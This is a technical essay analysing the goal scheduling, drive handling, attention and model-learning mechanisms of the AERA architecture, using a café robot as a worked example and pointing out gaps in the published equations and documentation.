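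A further rule handles details that have proved irrelevant. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to take a bus to Reykjavik University. It has seen two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates arrive there, and yellow buses with the numbers 14 and 15 go elsewhere. From the two successes it forms a precondition with a fixed colour and number but a variable for the plate. A sub-goal of finding out the plate then gets an expected value of zero, and in practice the executive does not create it. The system still looks for the colour, although it was the same in all four cases and so does not help predict where a bus is going.

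### What the equations leave unclear

Nivel and colleagues write that a goal's urgency becomes zero once its deadline has passed, so the scheduler eventually drops the job. But in Equation 1, the fraction is zero when no time is left, which makes the urgency 1. If the robot missed its deadline at table 4, the goal's expected value would be 0.51, higher than at any time while the robot could still succeed.

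Changing the equation to give zero after the deadline would solve this problem, but it would create a worse one by preventing the system from making predictions from what it observes. Sensor readings hold for a single instant, so they are past their deadline as soon as they arrive, and their expected value would be zero. A consistent system would therefore have to treat observations and goals separately, keeping the current equation for observations and using the rule in the text for goals.

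The assessment jobs may limit the damage. When a goal fails at its deadline, the executive cancels its sub-goals and the jobs attached to them. A timer triggers this regardless of the priorities. These cancellations probably clear away most expired work, although the text attributes this to fading urgency.

A goal's urgency also depends on unrelated inputs. Suppose the café's dishwasher starts a longer programme, and the robot now predicts that it will finish in 990 seconds instead of 90. The denominator in Equation 1 rises from 100 to 1,000. The urgency of reaching table 4 rises to 0.98 and that of shutting the door to 0.92, so the two goals are now almost equally urgent despite their different deadlines. Their expected values become 0.50 and 0.74, so the door now comes first. In this example, any prediction or fact that extends more than about 177 seconds ahead reverses the order. A designer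 could prevent this by measuring urgency against a fixed time span.

A more basic gap is that Equation 6 does not define a value for a model with no pending goals or predictions, because it takes the highest expected value among the model's outputs. If the missing value is counted as zero, which is the obvious choice, a model with no pending goals has a forward chaining priority of zero, and a model with no pending predictions has a backward chaining priority of zero. A new model has neither goals nor predictions, so it cannot produce either until it has produced the other.

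At start-up this would apply to every model in the seed. The highest utility would also be zero, so the equation would divide zero by zero. If the executive cancels jobs with zero priority, as Nivel and colleagues describe, the system can never start. If idle threads run such jobs anyway, the system can start, but a new model's jobs will still not run while the processor is busy.

A working implementation therefore needs a default utility for new models, which the seven equations do not include. A low default would keep the system focused on models that already serve its goals and leave new ones untested for a long time, while a high default would let untried models take processor time from proven ones.

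### Does anything measure importance?

Nivel and colleagues' first functional requirement for AERA is that it fulfil its designers' goals and constraints, "with possibly several different priorities". When resources run short, the system should concentrate on the most important tasks and postpone or drop the rest. In the other 2013 report, Nivel and colleagues similarly measure performance by counting the goals that the system achieves, "moderated by their respective importance".

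None of the equations has a term for importance. Utility is calculated entirely from urgency, which depends on deadlines, reliability, which depends on past predictions, and likelihood, which depends on the reliability of a chain of models. Nivel and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "value" they mean an assessment, learned from experience, of how achievable the system's goals are, not a hard-coded measure. The equations would rank stopping a child from falling and straightening a tablecloth equally if the robot had both goals, with the same deadlines and equally reliable chains of models.

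A drive's likelihood is the only number in the equations that a programmer sets for each drive, and it could serve as a weight. A programmer might give the drive to protect people a likelihood of 1 and the drive to keep the café tidy a likelihood of 0.5. Sub-goals that serve tidiness would then start with half the value of those that serve protection.

This works only if a drive's likelihood carries over to its sub-goals, which is uncertain. Equation 3 multiplies the reliabilities of the models in the chain and, taken literally, leaves out the likelihood of the drive where the chain starts. This makes no difference for predictions, because sensor inputs have a likelihood of 1. For goals, the likelihood set by the programmer would be lost after the first step, and both drives would pass on the same value.

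Even if the number does carry over, it is a weak way to prioritize drives. A chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.8, multiplies a likelihood by 0.512, so halving a drive's likelihood has about the same effect as adding three such models to its chain. Suppose the designer gives protecting a child a likelihood of 1 and straightening a tablecloth a likelihood of 0.5. If the robot needs four of these models to protect the child and one to straighten the tablecloth, the resulting likelihoods are 0.41 and 0.40, almost equal despite the designer's preference. No drive can have a likelihood above 1, so the designer can only emphasize one drive by lowering the others. If a drive's likelihood starts too low, its sub-goals will fall below the likelihood filter, and the system will ignore them even when it has time to spare.

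A model's utility also does not depend on how many goals the model serves. The equation takes only the highest of the model's values and uses the other models only to scale the result, so a model that contributes to ten goals worth 0.3 each has the same utility as one that contributes to a single goal worth 0.3. Nivel and colleagues nevertheless state that utility reflects the value of running the model for the system as a whole, because it combines the expected values of all current goals. Adding up a model's values would favour widely useful models, but it would also let many trivial goals outweigh a vital one.

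Nivel and colleagues conclude that attention in AERA is explicitly goal-driven, since job priorities ultimately derive from the expected value of goals. This is right in that models with pending goals predict first. But the ranking among those goals depends on which are due soon and which the system knows how to reach. It reflects what the designers care about most only as far as they have expressed it through deadlines and the likelihoods of drives.

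### The equations and the published code

The public documentation of AERA's code confirms one part of this design, the division between jobs that wait their turn and jobs that a timer triggers. According to the README, the program starts separate threads for "reduction" jobs and time jobs, and other parts of the code add new jobs to the two queues.

The README does not mention any order of priority within the first queue. Its checklist of functions has no entry for urgency, utility or the ranking of jobs, though groups, the propagation of saliency and the rating of some models are ticked. The closest entry is automatic focus, which is not ticked. The documentation therefore does not support the assumption that the published program ranks jobs by the equations. But a README can easily omit a mechanism that the code contains, so the omission is not evidence that the scheduler ignores the equations.

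The home page of AERA's website still presents "value-driven dynamic priority scheduling" as the way the system controls its many lines of reasoning. But in the site's FAQ, AERA's developers say it is hard to coordinate vast numbers of small parallel processes to within a few milliseconds. They had to tackle several problems without support from existing tools, and they concede that "many are only partially solved".

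## Seeded goals: how they enter, conflict and are postponed

AERA's designers give the system its purposes as drives, the top-level goals in the seed whose fulfilment no sensor can detect. Planning starts from drives, so the system's behaviour depends heavily on which drives are active and which goal takes priority when two conflict.

### Drives, sub-goals, constraints and rewards

A drive comes from a program in the seed, serves no higher goal and returns after failing. A sub-goal comes from a model and exists only to serve the goal above it, and the executive cancels it when that goal succeeds or fails.

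Nivel and colleagues treat a constraint as a goal to avoid some state, and a drive can be a constraint. For example, the café robot might have a drive never to bump into a guest. AERA has no separate machinery for constraints, so they compete with other goals instead of ruling plans out. When the executive chains backward from a goal to avoid something, the resulting sub-goal is also to avoid something. If a model links fast driving to collisions, the goal of not colliding leads to the sub-goal of not driving fast. This removes one cause of collisions, but not the causes AERA has no model of.

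A drive also differs from a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the learner receives after acting and tries to maximise over time. A drive specifies a state, and its outcome is either success or failure. AERA keeps no running total of successes to maximise. A reward from the owner can count as fulfilling a drive, but it enters memory as an ordinary fact.

### Pleasing the interviewer

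The designers have to write the top-level model by hand, because the models the system learns from observation only connect events it can observe, and it cannot observe the fulfilment of a drive.

In the experiments in which AERA learned to conduct interviews, the seed contained the goal of "pleasing the interviewer". Microphones and motion trackers do not register pleasure, so Nivel and colleagues counted the interviewer as pleased when he or she said "thank you" or asked a new question. With the thank-you as the sign of success, the drive works as follows:

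1. A program in the seed puts the drive into memory.
2. The drive matches the right-hand pattern of the top-level model, which produces an observable goal: the interviewer says "thank you" by a certain time.
3. Ordinary models take over. An early prototype had learned by watching two people that interviewers thank interviewees who do what they want. Chaining backward through such a model produces the sub-goal of doing what the interviewer asked, such as picking up a blue cube.
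4. The speech recogniser reports a "thank you". The observable goal succeeds, and the top-level model passes this outcome on to the program that issued the drive.

For the second, harder experiment, the designers added models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak. In each case the system pursues an observable event, which may be a poor sign of what the designers wanted. For example, an interviewer may ask a new question because the last answer was hopeless.

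The thank-you and the new question are alternative ways to satisfy the drive. Replicode has no "or", so a designer has to write a separate model for each, but the specification by Nivel and Thórisson allows only one top-level model per drive. A designer who follows this rule could write two ordinary models that lead to an intermediate fact, "the interviewer has responded well", and one top-level model that links that fact to the drive. The report on the architecture describes a looser arrangement, in which a drive has several top-level models, each covering one way to satisfy or fail it.

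### How drives return

Nivel and Thórisson use the term "drive injectors" for the programs that issue drives. An injector reacts to what happened the last time the drive was issued. It might re-issue the drive immediately after a failure and wait for a while after a success. The injectors are in their own group, separate from the models, so the system can switch drives on and off without affecting anything else.

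According to Nivel and colleagues, re-issuing a drive serves two purposes. It restarts backward chaining, which gives failed sub-goals another chance in what may be better circumstances. It also keeps the system responding to needs that never go away. For example, a robot's battery keeps draining, so the goal of having enough energy has to come back however often the robot achieves it.

The prototype had no drives yet. Its top-level goal was for the interviewer to thank the interviewee, and a program deleted this goal as soon as someone said thank you. Without that program, the system would have kept pursuing the goal forever, because no model had produced it and the executive therefore did not monitor it.

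In Replicode, no other model may act as a requirement on a top-level model, so no learned requirement can block a top-level model and cut its drive off from the rest of the system. This rule leaves open whether the system could rewrite the drive or the top-level model itself.

Top-level models also make no predictions. They only report to the drives group whether their observable goal succeeded. The reliability formula gives a model that never predicts anything a reliability of 0 / 1 = 0, so every goal derived from the drive would have a likelihood of zero. The designers must therefore set the reliability of a top-level model by hand. In the café, model A1 turns a drive into the goal of serving a guest, so its reliability of 0.8 would have to be set by hand too.

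### Trying out sub-goals before acting

A goal can often be reached in several ways, some of which defeat other goals or even the goal they are supposed to serve. The executive therefore marks every new sub-goal as simulated and works out what would follow if the sub-goal were achieved, before committing to it or cancelling it. Goals to which the system has committed are called *actual* goals.

The Replicode specification limits this process to a percentage of the time left before the goal's deadline, subject to a minimum and a maximum. The executive uses the first half of that time to chain backward from the actual goal to simulated sub-goals, and from those to further sub-goals. It then assumes, with a likelihood of 1, that the deepest sub-goals have succeeded, and uses the second half to chain forward and see which other goals would succeed or fail. If the percentage were 10 and the robot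 had 20 seconds to reach table 4, the limit would be two seconds, with one second for each half.

In Nivel and colleagues' later account, the two directions run at the same time. Each simulated sub-goal immediately comes with a simulated prediction of its success, and the executive keeps exploring until the command at the end of the chain has to start. The system then decides from the top of the chain down, because it can commit to a sub-goal only if the goal directly above it is already actual. Once it has committed to every goal above the command, it sends the command to the motor.

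Suppose the executive is deciding about a sub-goal G, which serves the actual goal G₀. The 2013 paper has three rules:

- **No conflict:** if no prediction says that an actual goal will fail, commit to G.
- **Conflict:** if G would make another actual goal G₁ fail, compare the expected values of G₀ and G₁. If G₁ is worth more, cancel G. Otherwise commit to it.
- **Redundancy:** if a different goal G₂ is also predicted to bring about G₀, and G₂ has a higher expected value than G, cancel G.

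The printed rule for conflicts must contain an error. Under it, the executive cancels or commits to G₀, although the decision is about G and G₀ is already actual. Nivel and colleagues add that G₀ would probably fail if the executive cancelled all its sub-goals, which makes sense only if the executive cancels sub-goals one at a time under the rule.

### A conflict in the café

Suppose the café robot has committed to both of its earlier goals: reaching table 4 within 20 seconds (worth 0.41) and having the side door shut within 80 seconds (worth 0.16).

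One way to shut the door is to drive over and push it. The executive chains forward from the assumption that the robot has done this. Its models predict that the robot will still be at the door when it should be at table 4. The goal of reaching table 4 is worth more than the goal of shutting the door, so the executive cancels the sub-goal of driving to the door.

The goal of shutting the door remains, and the robot can look for another way to achieve it. Asking a waiter to shut the door would not make the robot late, so the executive can commit to that. If no waiter is free, the robot goes to table 4, which doesn't conflict with shutting the door because the robot will still have 60 seconds to do that afterwards. Once it has served the guest, driving to the door no longer conflicts with another goal, and the executive commits to it. The system therefore postpones the lower-valued goal without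 having a rule for postponing goals.

On a busier evening, serving tasks might keep arriving, each conflicting with the goal of shutting the door and postponing it again. Each serving task has a likelihood of 0.512, so its expected value cannot exceed 0.512, even at its deadline. Shutting the door has a likelihood of 0.8. If the most distant deadline in memory stays 90 seconds away, shutting the door outranks every such task once it has less than 36 seconds left. A goal with a likelihood of only 0.3 would lose to each new serving task, worth 0.41 on arrival, until its own deadline had passed.

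The redundancy rule would apply if the robot could reach table 4 by either of two aisles. The executive would keep the route with the higher expected value and cancel the other.

This works only if the robot has a model that predicts the conflict. If it has never learned how long it takes to cross the room, it can't predict that it will be late for table 4, and the executive commits to driving to the door because the rules let it proceed when no conflict is predicted. A young system with few models will therefore commit to plans that a more experienced one would reject.

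### Where the Replicode specification differs

The specification protects actual goals much more strongly. If a simulated plan would make any actual goal fail, the executive discards the plan, regardless of how important the plan's goal and the threatened goal are. It compares their importance only when the threatened goal is still simulated.

In the café, both versions stop the robot from driving to the door. They differ when the more valuable goal needs the disruptive plan. Suppose a glass is about to roll off a nearby counter, and catching it would make the robot late for table 4. Under the 2013 paper's rule, the robot tries to catch the glass if that goal has the higher expected value. Under the specification, it lets the glass fall because it has already committed to reaching table 4. The specification's rule could also cause deadlock. If two actual goals conflict so that every plan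 for either one defeats the other, the executive discards all the plans and starts a new simulation, and this repeats until the situation changes or a deadline passes.

The two documents also differ in how much a predicted failure counts. In the paper, it counts in full if its likelihood is high enough to pass the general filter. In the specification, a goal's importance is the product of its likelihood, a function of the time left, and the likelihood of the strongest prediction about its success or failure, so a predicted failure counts for less when its likelihood is lower.

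Like the paper, the third document, Nivel and colleagues' report on the architecture, says that only *more important* goals can block a plan. It then refers readers for details to the Replicode specification, which gives a different rule. Comparing the goals' importance is more sensible for a system that has to react to emergencies, while the specification's rule would make the system more predictable once it had committed to a plan.

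The specification also distinguishes alternative sub-goals from mandatory ones, which the three rules do not. The executive commits to all the mandatory sub-goals but only to the best of the alternatives. For example, to keep a full tray level, the robot can carry it with one arm or both, but it must avoid both sharp turns and bumps, since either would spill the drinks.

If AERA commits to a plan but later predicts that the goal will fail anyway, it drops the plan and simulates again. If it predicts, before committing to any plan, that a goal will succeed, it stops simulating because it doesn't need to act.

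The published code covers only part of this design. In the README's checklist, IIIM, the Icelandic institute that helps develop AERA, ticks the creation of simulated goals from drives and the commitment to both mandatory and alternative sub-goals. Six related functions are unticked, one for choosing between contradictory predictions and five for goals that something should *not* happen. Constraints take this second form, so they have weaker documented support than goals to achieve something.

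Nivel and colleagues do not claim that the design guarantees either kind. They call the lack of a guarantee a severe limitation for mission-critical uses, where designers need to be sure the system respects their constraints, and leave the problem to future work.

### Measuring overload

Simulation takes processor time, and a busy system can fall behind. The executive regularly reports its own delays, so programs can detect when the system is behind.

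In Replicode, each report contains four numbers, which are two average waiting times for both the latest period and the one before. The first average is how long ordinary jobs waited for a thread to pick them up, so a high value is bad. The second is how long threads waited for a timed job to come due, so a high value is good because the threads were ready early. Comparing the two periods shows whether the situation is getting worse.

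The 2013 paper adds more detailed measurements, including the share of jobs that the executive cancelled and, for each kind of job, the priority below which it cancelled them. A system with this information could distinguish a general slowdown from one in which most of the cancelled jobs are, say, planning jobs.

The three documents propose overlapping lists of responses:

| Response | How it saves time | What the system loses |
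|---|---|---|
| Raise the thresholds for likelihood or saliency | Chains of predictions and sub-goals end sooner | Plans with many steps |
| Raise the thresholds for running and keeping models | Fewer models create jobs | Models with middling records |
| Shorten simulation | The executive explores fewer consequences | Warnings of conflicts |
| Delete models that have not been useful recently | Fewer models match each input | Knowledge of rare situations |
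| Lower the priority of some drives, or switch them off | Their sub-goals no longer create jobs | Progress on those drives |

Shortening simulation also makes the executive more likely to commit to conflicting sub-goals, because it commits to any sub-goal for which it has predicted no conflict, and with less time it predicts fewer conflicts. This happens when the system is overloaded, which is also when its goals are most likely to compete.

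In the report on the architecture, Nivel and colleagues also propose making the system learn less. It stops looking for new models of a kind of goal once its success rate for that kind reaches a threshold. They suggest raising this threshold so that the system accepts a lower success rate, but by their description of the mechanism, they would have to lower it.

### Switching off a drive

The formulas for job priority contain no term for how much the designers care about a goal, but drives have a separate priority that reflects this. Nivel and colleagues let developers rank the drives, and define a drive's priority as the activation of the program that re-issues it. When the system is overloaded, raising the activation threshold of the drives group switches off the least important drives first.

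Suppose the injectors for protecting guests, serving them and keeping the café tidy have activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, all three drives return as usual. If the threshold rises to 0.5, the robot stops tidying, and at 0.7 it stops serving as well.

This ranking affects only whether each injector is above the threshold. As long as all three are above it, the numbers don't affect which jobs run first or which goal wins a conflict, so a tidying task with a close deadline can still take priority over protecting a guest. The designers' priorities matter only when the threshold is raised.

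Switching off an injector takes effect only after a delay. It prevents the drive from being issued again, but the drive already issued remains, and its sub-goals keep creating jobs until it succeeds or fails.

Switching the drive back on can be harder. An injector reacts to a notice that the drive has succeeded or failed. It misses the notice if the notice arrives while the injector is off and Replicode presents it to programs only at the moment it becomes salient. Even if the threshold later falls again, the injector has no new notice to react to, so the drive never returns. The injectors in the report on the architecture avoid this problem because they also re-issue a drive when they have received no outcome for some time. A designer who relied on the specification alone would have to add such a rule.

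### Who responds to overload

In the report on the architecture, Nivel and colleagues assign these responses to a *meta-system*, a second system that supervises the first and can be another instance of AERA. It takes the first system's measurements as sensor inputs and acts by changing that system's thresholds. The supervised system therefore does not choose which of its drives to suspend.

A paper from December 2013 loosens this arrangement. It gives the responsibility to a meta-system "or the system itself", whose models can change the likelihood and reliability thresholds. If they could also change the threshold of the drives group, the system could suspend one drive as an ordinary step in a plan to fulfill another.

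No experiment has tested either arrangement. Nivel and colleagues report that they implemented this kind of self-control and that it worked, but the system in their interview experiments did not use it.

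## Attention to goals and attention to surprise

People have two kinds of attention. Goal-driven (or top-down) attention selects information relevant to the current task. Novelty-driven (or bottom-up) attention picks up new or unexpected events, regardless of the task. Guests at a noisy party use both when they follow one conversation and still notice someone across the room saying their name.

AERA derives its job priorities from goals and predictions, so its attention is goal-driven. Suppose the café robot is on its way to table 4 when the smoke alarm in the storeroom starts ringing. None of its goals or predictions involves the alarm. If its attention is purely goal-driven, it may carry on serving while a fire spreads that will soon make all its goals impossible to achieve. Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson (2012), in *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, argue that an unexpected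 event may threaten the goals a system is already pursuing or give it reason to form a new one. They also reject attention driven only by novelty, because a system that worked that way could not carry out tasks that require several steps and some planning.

The two kinds of attention compete for the same resources. Helgason and Thórisson write in *Attention Capabilities for AI Systems* that much AI research has avoided choosing how to allocate resources by assuming they are infinite. Helgason and colleagues want the system to learn from experience how to balance the two kinds of attention, because the right balance depends on the situation. They also argue against a filter that decides whether to process each input as it arrives, because it isn't yet known how much computing power will be free. Instead, they would score the inputs and let them compete for processing time when it becomes available.

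### Scoring data by relevance to goals

Helgi Páll Helgason worked this proposal out in detail in his doctoral thesis at Reykjavik University, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2013). He also co-wrote the 2013 reports on AERA, but he intended the design for any architecture with many small programs that react to data, provided the architecture has goals, makes predictions and treats internal and external data alike.

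The goal-driven part works as follows:

1. When the system produces a goal or prediction, the mechanism derives one pattern from each condition in it and replaces specific values with wildcards.
2. The pattern takes over the goal's priority. If predictions have no priority of their own, the mechanism can use the priority of the goal the prediction serves, the prediction's likelihood or a default.
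3. The mechanism compares incoming data with the patterns, starting with those of highest priority, so a shortage of time affects the least important patterns first.
4. A match raises the saliency of the data item in proportion to the pattern's priority.
5. When the goal or prediction succeeds, fails or lapses, its patterns disappear.

For example, the goal of having the robot at table 4 produces a pattern that matches any position of the robot, so every new reading of its position gains saliency. The priority in step 2 represents the goal's importance relative to other goals, which AERA's formulas for job priority don't include.

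### Scoring novelty

The ideal measure of novelty, in Helgason's view, would be how poorly a new event compresses together with everything the system has experienced before. Since no system has time to compute this, the design approximates it by counting. It sorts data into a tree of categories, such as "observation", "observation of the smoke alarm" and "observation of the smoke alarm's state", and records how often each one occurs. Two scores follow from the counts:

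- *Qualitative novelty* measures how unusual this kind of information is. It is the average of (1 − the category's share of all past data) over the categories the item belongs to.
- *Quantitative novelty* measures how unusual the particular value is. For numbers, the mechanism keeps a running mean and standard deviation, in which recent values count more, and gives higher scores to less probable values. For discrete values, it counts how often each one has occurred.

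The overall novelty is the average of the two, and the mechanism adds it to the item's saliency. If the item fits no existing category, it gets the maximum score.

Suppose the smoke alarm reports its state constantly, 80% of the robot's data are observations, and 2% are reports from the alarm. The qualitative novelty of each report is (0.2 + 0.98 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.72. If only one report in 1,000 has been "ringing", that value has a quantitative novelty of 0.999. A "ringing" report then scores 0.86 overall, while a "silent" report scores 0.36.

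The result depends heavily on how the sensor reports. If the alarm sends a message only when it rings, the first message gets the maximum score. After that, "ringing" is the only value the system has received from the alarm, so its quantitative novelty is zero. If such messages make up 0.1% of the data, the second ring scores 0.37, about the same as routine silence from the other alarm.

The design thus reproduces habituation, in which people and animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. The counts also decay over time, and the mechanism deletes a category when its count reaches zero. It can therefore treat an alarm that last rang long ago as completely new.

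New objects cause a different problem, because the system gives each one its own identifier and the first observation of it fits no existing category. In a busy café, each guest who walks in would therefore get the maximum novelty of 1 and outrank the familiar alarm, which scores 0.86. Helgason's optional extension, which compares a value with those of similar objects, doesn't remove this effect.

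### Choosing programs and dividing the effort

Salient data also need a program to process them. Whenever the system achieves a goal, Helgason's mechanism traces which programs contributed and stores an entry for each, with a description of the goal and a usefulness score based on the goal's priority. When a similar goal comes up, the mechanism raises the activation of those programs. It also generalises the entries. For instance, experience of moving one rectangle to two places can become an entry for moving it anywhere, and later an entry for moving any shape. If nothing in the history resembles the new goal, the system has to rely on its general learning abilities.

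This method responds only to goals, so it can't find a program for a surprising event that hasn't yet led to a goal. The 2012 paper has an additional process for such events, which raises the activation of programs that can handle the most salient data. The thesis doesn't list this process among the mechanism's components.

Two settings control the effort. The *deliberation ratio* is the share of all processing power that goes to attention itself. The *focused/alert ratio* divides most of that share between goal-driven and novelty-driven scoring. The system can adjust both, but Helgason leaves it to the host architecture to learn how. In an example from the thesis, a system with an urgent goal gradually shifts resources away from novelty as the deadline approaches, then restores the earlier balance once it has achieved the goal. Each kind of scoring always keeps some minimum, but the robot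 would still be least alert to unexpected events in the last few seconds before it has to be at table 4.

Helgason argues that attention can score every input and still save work, because a small fixed calculation takes far less computation than full processing, which can set off a long chain of further work. If even the scoring takes too much time, he suggests using predictions to guess when relevant data will arrive, and otherwise spreading the checks evenly so that no sense goes unmonitored for long.

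### An invented example in place of a test

Helgason didn't test the complete mechanism. He evaluated it in the thesis by reasoning through the example of an imaginary self-driving car, and wrote in the conclusion that nobody had yet implemented the novelty-driven part. A year later, *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems* (Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) still presented the design as a proposal.

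In the imaginary case, a child appears on the pavement. The observation gets the maximum novelty score, which brings it to the attention of a program for the car's most important standing goal, to avoid hitting pedestrians. The program creates a goal about this particular child, and a new pattern then makes everything about the child salient. When the child steps into the road, the system predicts a collision and compares its options. Braking scores 0.7, swerving into the other lane 0.2, and driving onto the pavement or doing nothing 0. The car brakes and sounds its horn, which doesn't interfere with braking.

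The example shows how the parts are supposed to work together, but it is weak support for novelty scoring. The car had a standing goal about pedestrians, and a general pedestrian pattern derived from that goal would also have detected the child.

### Auto Focus and the control of sensors

AERA selects inputs with a function called Auto Focus. According to the report on the architecture by Nivel and colleagues, Auto Focus discards every raw input that doesn't share at least one value with a current goal or prediction. It also starts a learning process for each new goal and prediction. Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson had argued against this kind of filter a year earlier, since a discarded input can no longer compete for processing time.

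In Helgason's slightly different account, Auto Focus compares data with the patterns of these learning processes. The processes exist only for goals and predictions whose models still need improvement, so the account, taken literally, implies that AERA would discard data about goals it has already mastered. Nivel and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it covers all current goals and predictions.

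Models also direct AERA's attention by controlling its sensors. The prototype's seed, for example, included a command to look at a given position by a given deadline. Helgason adds that a system can change how often a sensor takes readings and should use its predictions to set up sensors in time to observe the outcome. If the café robot predicts that a waiter will shut the side door, it needs a camera pointed at the door at the predicted time. But that camera may miss smoke elsewhere in the room, and no scoring method can pick out an event that the sensors didn't record.

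### How much of the design AERA shares

Helgason calls AERA the closest existing implementation of the design. The two have the following parts in common:

| Helgason's design | AERA in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Patterns from goals and predictions raise the saliency of matching data | Auto Focus uses similar patterns, but discards data that don't match |
| Counts of past data determine how novel an input is | No such counts; only a failed prediction is a surprise |
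| Programs gain activation if they helped to achieve similar goals | Models gain activation if they are able to run in the present situation |
| An adjustable ratio divides resources between goals and novelty | Helgason's description of AERA mentions no such ratio |

For the third part, Helgason explains that AERA constantly runs all its models in a partial mode to find which could react to the current data. Most models accept only narrowly defined inputs, so a model that can react probably comes from a similar situation. When Nivel and colleagues describe how they rate models, they mention only the success rate as the source of activation.

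It is hard to say which of these parts AERA adopted, because the same people worked on both designs at the same time. The 2012 paper also credits its basic principles to earlier systems, including Ikon Flux, AERA's predecessor.

The two designs differ most in how they define surprise. For Helgason, an event is surprising if it differs from past experience, while in AERA it has to contradict a prediction. The definitions would be roughly equivalent if AERA predicted everything, but it predicts only what is relevant to its goals and existing predictions. Helgason concludes that this makes AERA less able to notice other events that may matter. Helgason accepts that limiting predictions saves resources and that people have similar limits, but regards the human limits as a biological shortcoming that engineers need not copy.

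### Curiosity in idle time

In 2013, Bas Steunebrink and colleagues proposed that a system with limited resources should spend any spare capacity on curiosity. Their paper, *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Efficient, Effective, & Curious*, is on the AERA project's list of publications. A system can't store unused processor time, but it can use that time to learn, and better models will reduce the computation its future work requires.

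Helgason suggests that the system could use idle time to draw new conclusions from what it knows, simulate situations that might arise, observe its surroundings more closely or look for similarities between familiar things. These activities should relate to tasks it has had before, since a system that collected knowledge for its own sake would soon fill its memory.

Nivel and colleagues concede that AERA has no curiosity. It learns only from what it happens to observe, and it can't form hypotheses and test them by experiment. As a substitute, hand-written programs in the prototype gave the system random goals so that it would discover what its motor commands did. They removed these programs from the final system, and how to generate such goals in a principled way remained an open question. When AERA has time for lower-priority jobs, those jobs still come from its existing goals and inputs.

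### The smoke alarm

In the café, Auto Focus compares the report "storeroom alarm, ringing" with the robot's goals and predictions, finds no shared value and discards it. The report never becomes a job, so the robot would miss the alarm even if its processors were idle. A model linking alarms to fires would not help, because it would never receive the report. The report could pass the filter by coincidence if it named the alarm's location and the robot also had a goal concerning the storeroom, because the two would then share a value.

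A well-designed seed can cover dangers the system knows about. If the robot has a drive to protect its guests and a model that links a ringing alarm to harm, backward chaining can produce the goal that the alarm stays silent. That goal refers to the alarm, so Auto Focus will let the report through. The gap is therefore widest for dangers the system has no model of and for those whose goals have fallen below the likelihood threshold.

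AERA's developers also describe looser filters. Nivel and Thórisson's conference paper has a rule that any change of state is interesting, which would admit the alarm but also every opening door. The prototype kept inputs just because they occurred at the same time as something of interest. Nivel and colleagues also discuss an alarm whose sound comes before a flashing light. They say AERA's usual learning process can't capture the link between the two events because they have no value in common. They add a second process to learn such links, but it works only with inputs that have already passed the filter.

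Helgason and colleagues write that each task in NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang, has an urgency, which determines its share of processing, and a durability, which determines how quickly the urgency declines. Urgency in AERA does not decline over time in this way. The 2012 paper describes NARS as processing tasks strictly in order of urgency, but Helgason's thesis describes the choice as probabilistic, so that even a low-priority task has some chance of running. If the thesis is right, a report of the alarm would always have some chance of being processed, but it might wait a long time if its initial urgency were low. Neither account mentions a novelty bonus that would shorten the wait.

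Helgason's mechanism does best at noticing the alarm. The report of the alarm gets a score of 0.86, or 1 if the robot has never received one before, and competes for processing with the data about table 4. A high score makes processing more likely but does not guarantee it, and the report could still go unprocessed if several new guests arrive at that moment or if the robot has just reduced its alertness to meet a deadline. Helgason's example of an emergency, an unmanned aircraft under missile attack, assumes that the aircraft has survival as a top-level goal and can either recognise the missile or predict the collision. To respond to the alarm, the robot likewise needs a drive that a fire would threaten and a model that connects the alarm with the fire. Without both, it will continue to table 4 even if it notices the alarm.

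## How attention decides which new code is learned

If the designers haven't given the café robot a model that connects a smoke alarm with a fire, the robot has to learn one. AERA changes its own code mainly by adding and deleting such small models. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2014) write in *Bounded seed-AGI*, a conference paper on AERA, that by ranking its work according to value, the system "accumulates increasingly useful models of its experience".

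The ranking can affect what the system learns because building a model takes several jobs, which compete with the jobs for predicting and planning. If other jobs always come first, the executive eventually cancels the learning jobs and the system never builds the model.

### What counts as a surprise

Whenever the system produces a goal or a prediction, it also creates a *targeted pattern extractor*, a program that collects inputs until the deadline of that goal or prediction. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel and colleagues have the extractor build models in two cases:

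- The goal succeeds, but no model predicted the success. The new models are guesses about what caused it.
- The prediction fails, but no model predicted the failure. The new models are guesses about what went wrong.

The extractor builds nothing after an expected success or after the failure of a goal.

Nivel and Thórisson add a third case in the Replicode specification. Each state the system knows about, such as an object's position, has its own extractor. When the state changes and no model predicted the change, the extractor builds two models. The first links a possible cause to the new value, and the second makes the old value a condition for the first model.

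### From a surprise to a model

Suppose the café robot has the goal of having the side door shut. A waiter presses a button behind the bar, and two seconds later the door closes, which no model predicted. The extractor has collected the press of the button, a change of music, several readings of the robot's own position, and two facts about the waiter that already form a composite state. At the deadline, it proceeds as follows:

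1. It looks for a record of a model predicting that the door would shut. If there were one, it would stop here.
2. It removes every input that triggered a model, which takes out the readings of the robot's position.
3. It removes the inputs that belong to composite states, which takes out the two facts about the waiter.
4. It sorts the remaining inputs by time.
5. It creates an extraction job for each of them, one for the button and one for the music.

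Each extraction job assumes that its input caused the door to close, simply because it came first. Nivel and colleagues describe this as closer to guessing than to proving. The robot ends up with two models and relies on later predictions to show that the one about the music is false. In Nivel and colleagues' report on the architecture, the extractor starts from only the most recent remaining input. That takes less work, but it would wrongly attribute the door's closing to the music if the track had changed just after the waiter pressed the button.

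The job turns the cause and the effect into patterns by replacing their values with variables. If other inputs overlapped with the cause in time, it first combines them all into a new composite state. It then tries to connect the variables with equations from a short list of linear templates. Some templates add or multiply by a constant, and one adds a speed multiplied by the elapsed time. For example, if another robot is 2 metres from the bar, moves away at 0.5 metres per second and is 4 metres away four seconds later, the speed template fits, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. But "add 2" and "double" also fit, and one observation isn't enough to tell which is right.

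Some variables in the new model may still have no source. In the example, the model predicts that pressing a button shuts a door, but it doesn't specify which door. The job then takes the next older input and builds a second model, which predicts that the first will work. If that input is a label linking the button to the side door, the second model can supply the missing door. The two hand-lifting models have the same structure, with M1 supplying the hand's old position to M0. If the inputs run out, the job deletes any model that can't compute a deadline for its predictions, because the executive could never check those predictions.

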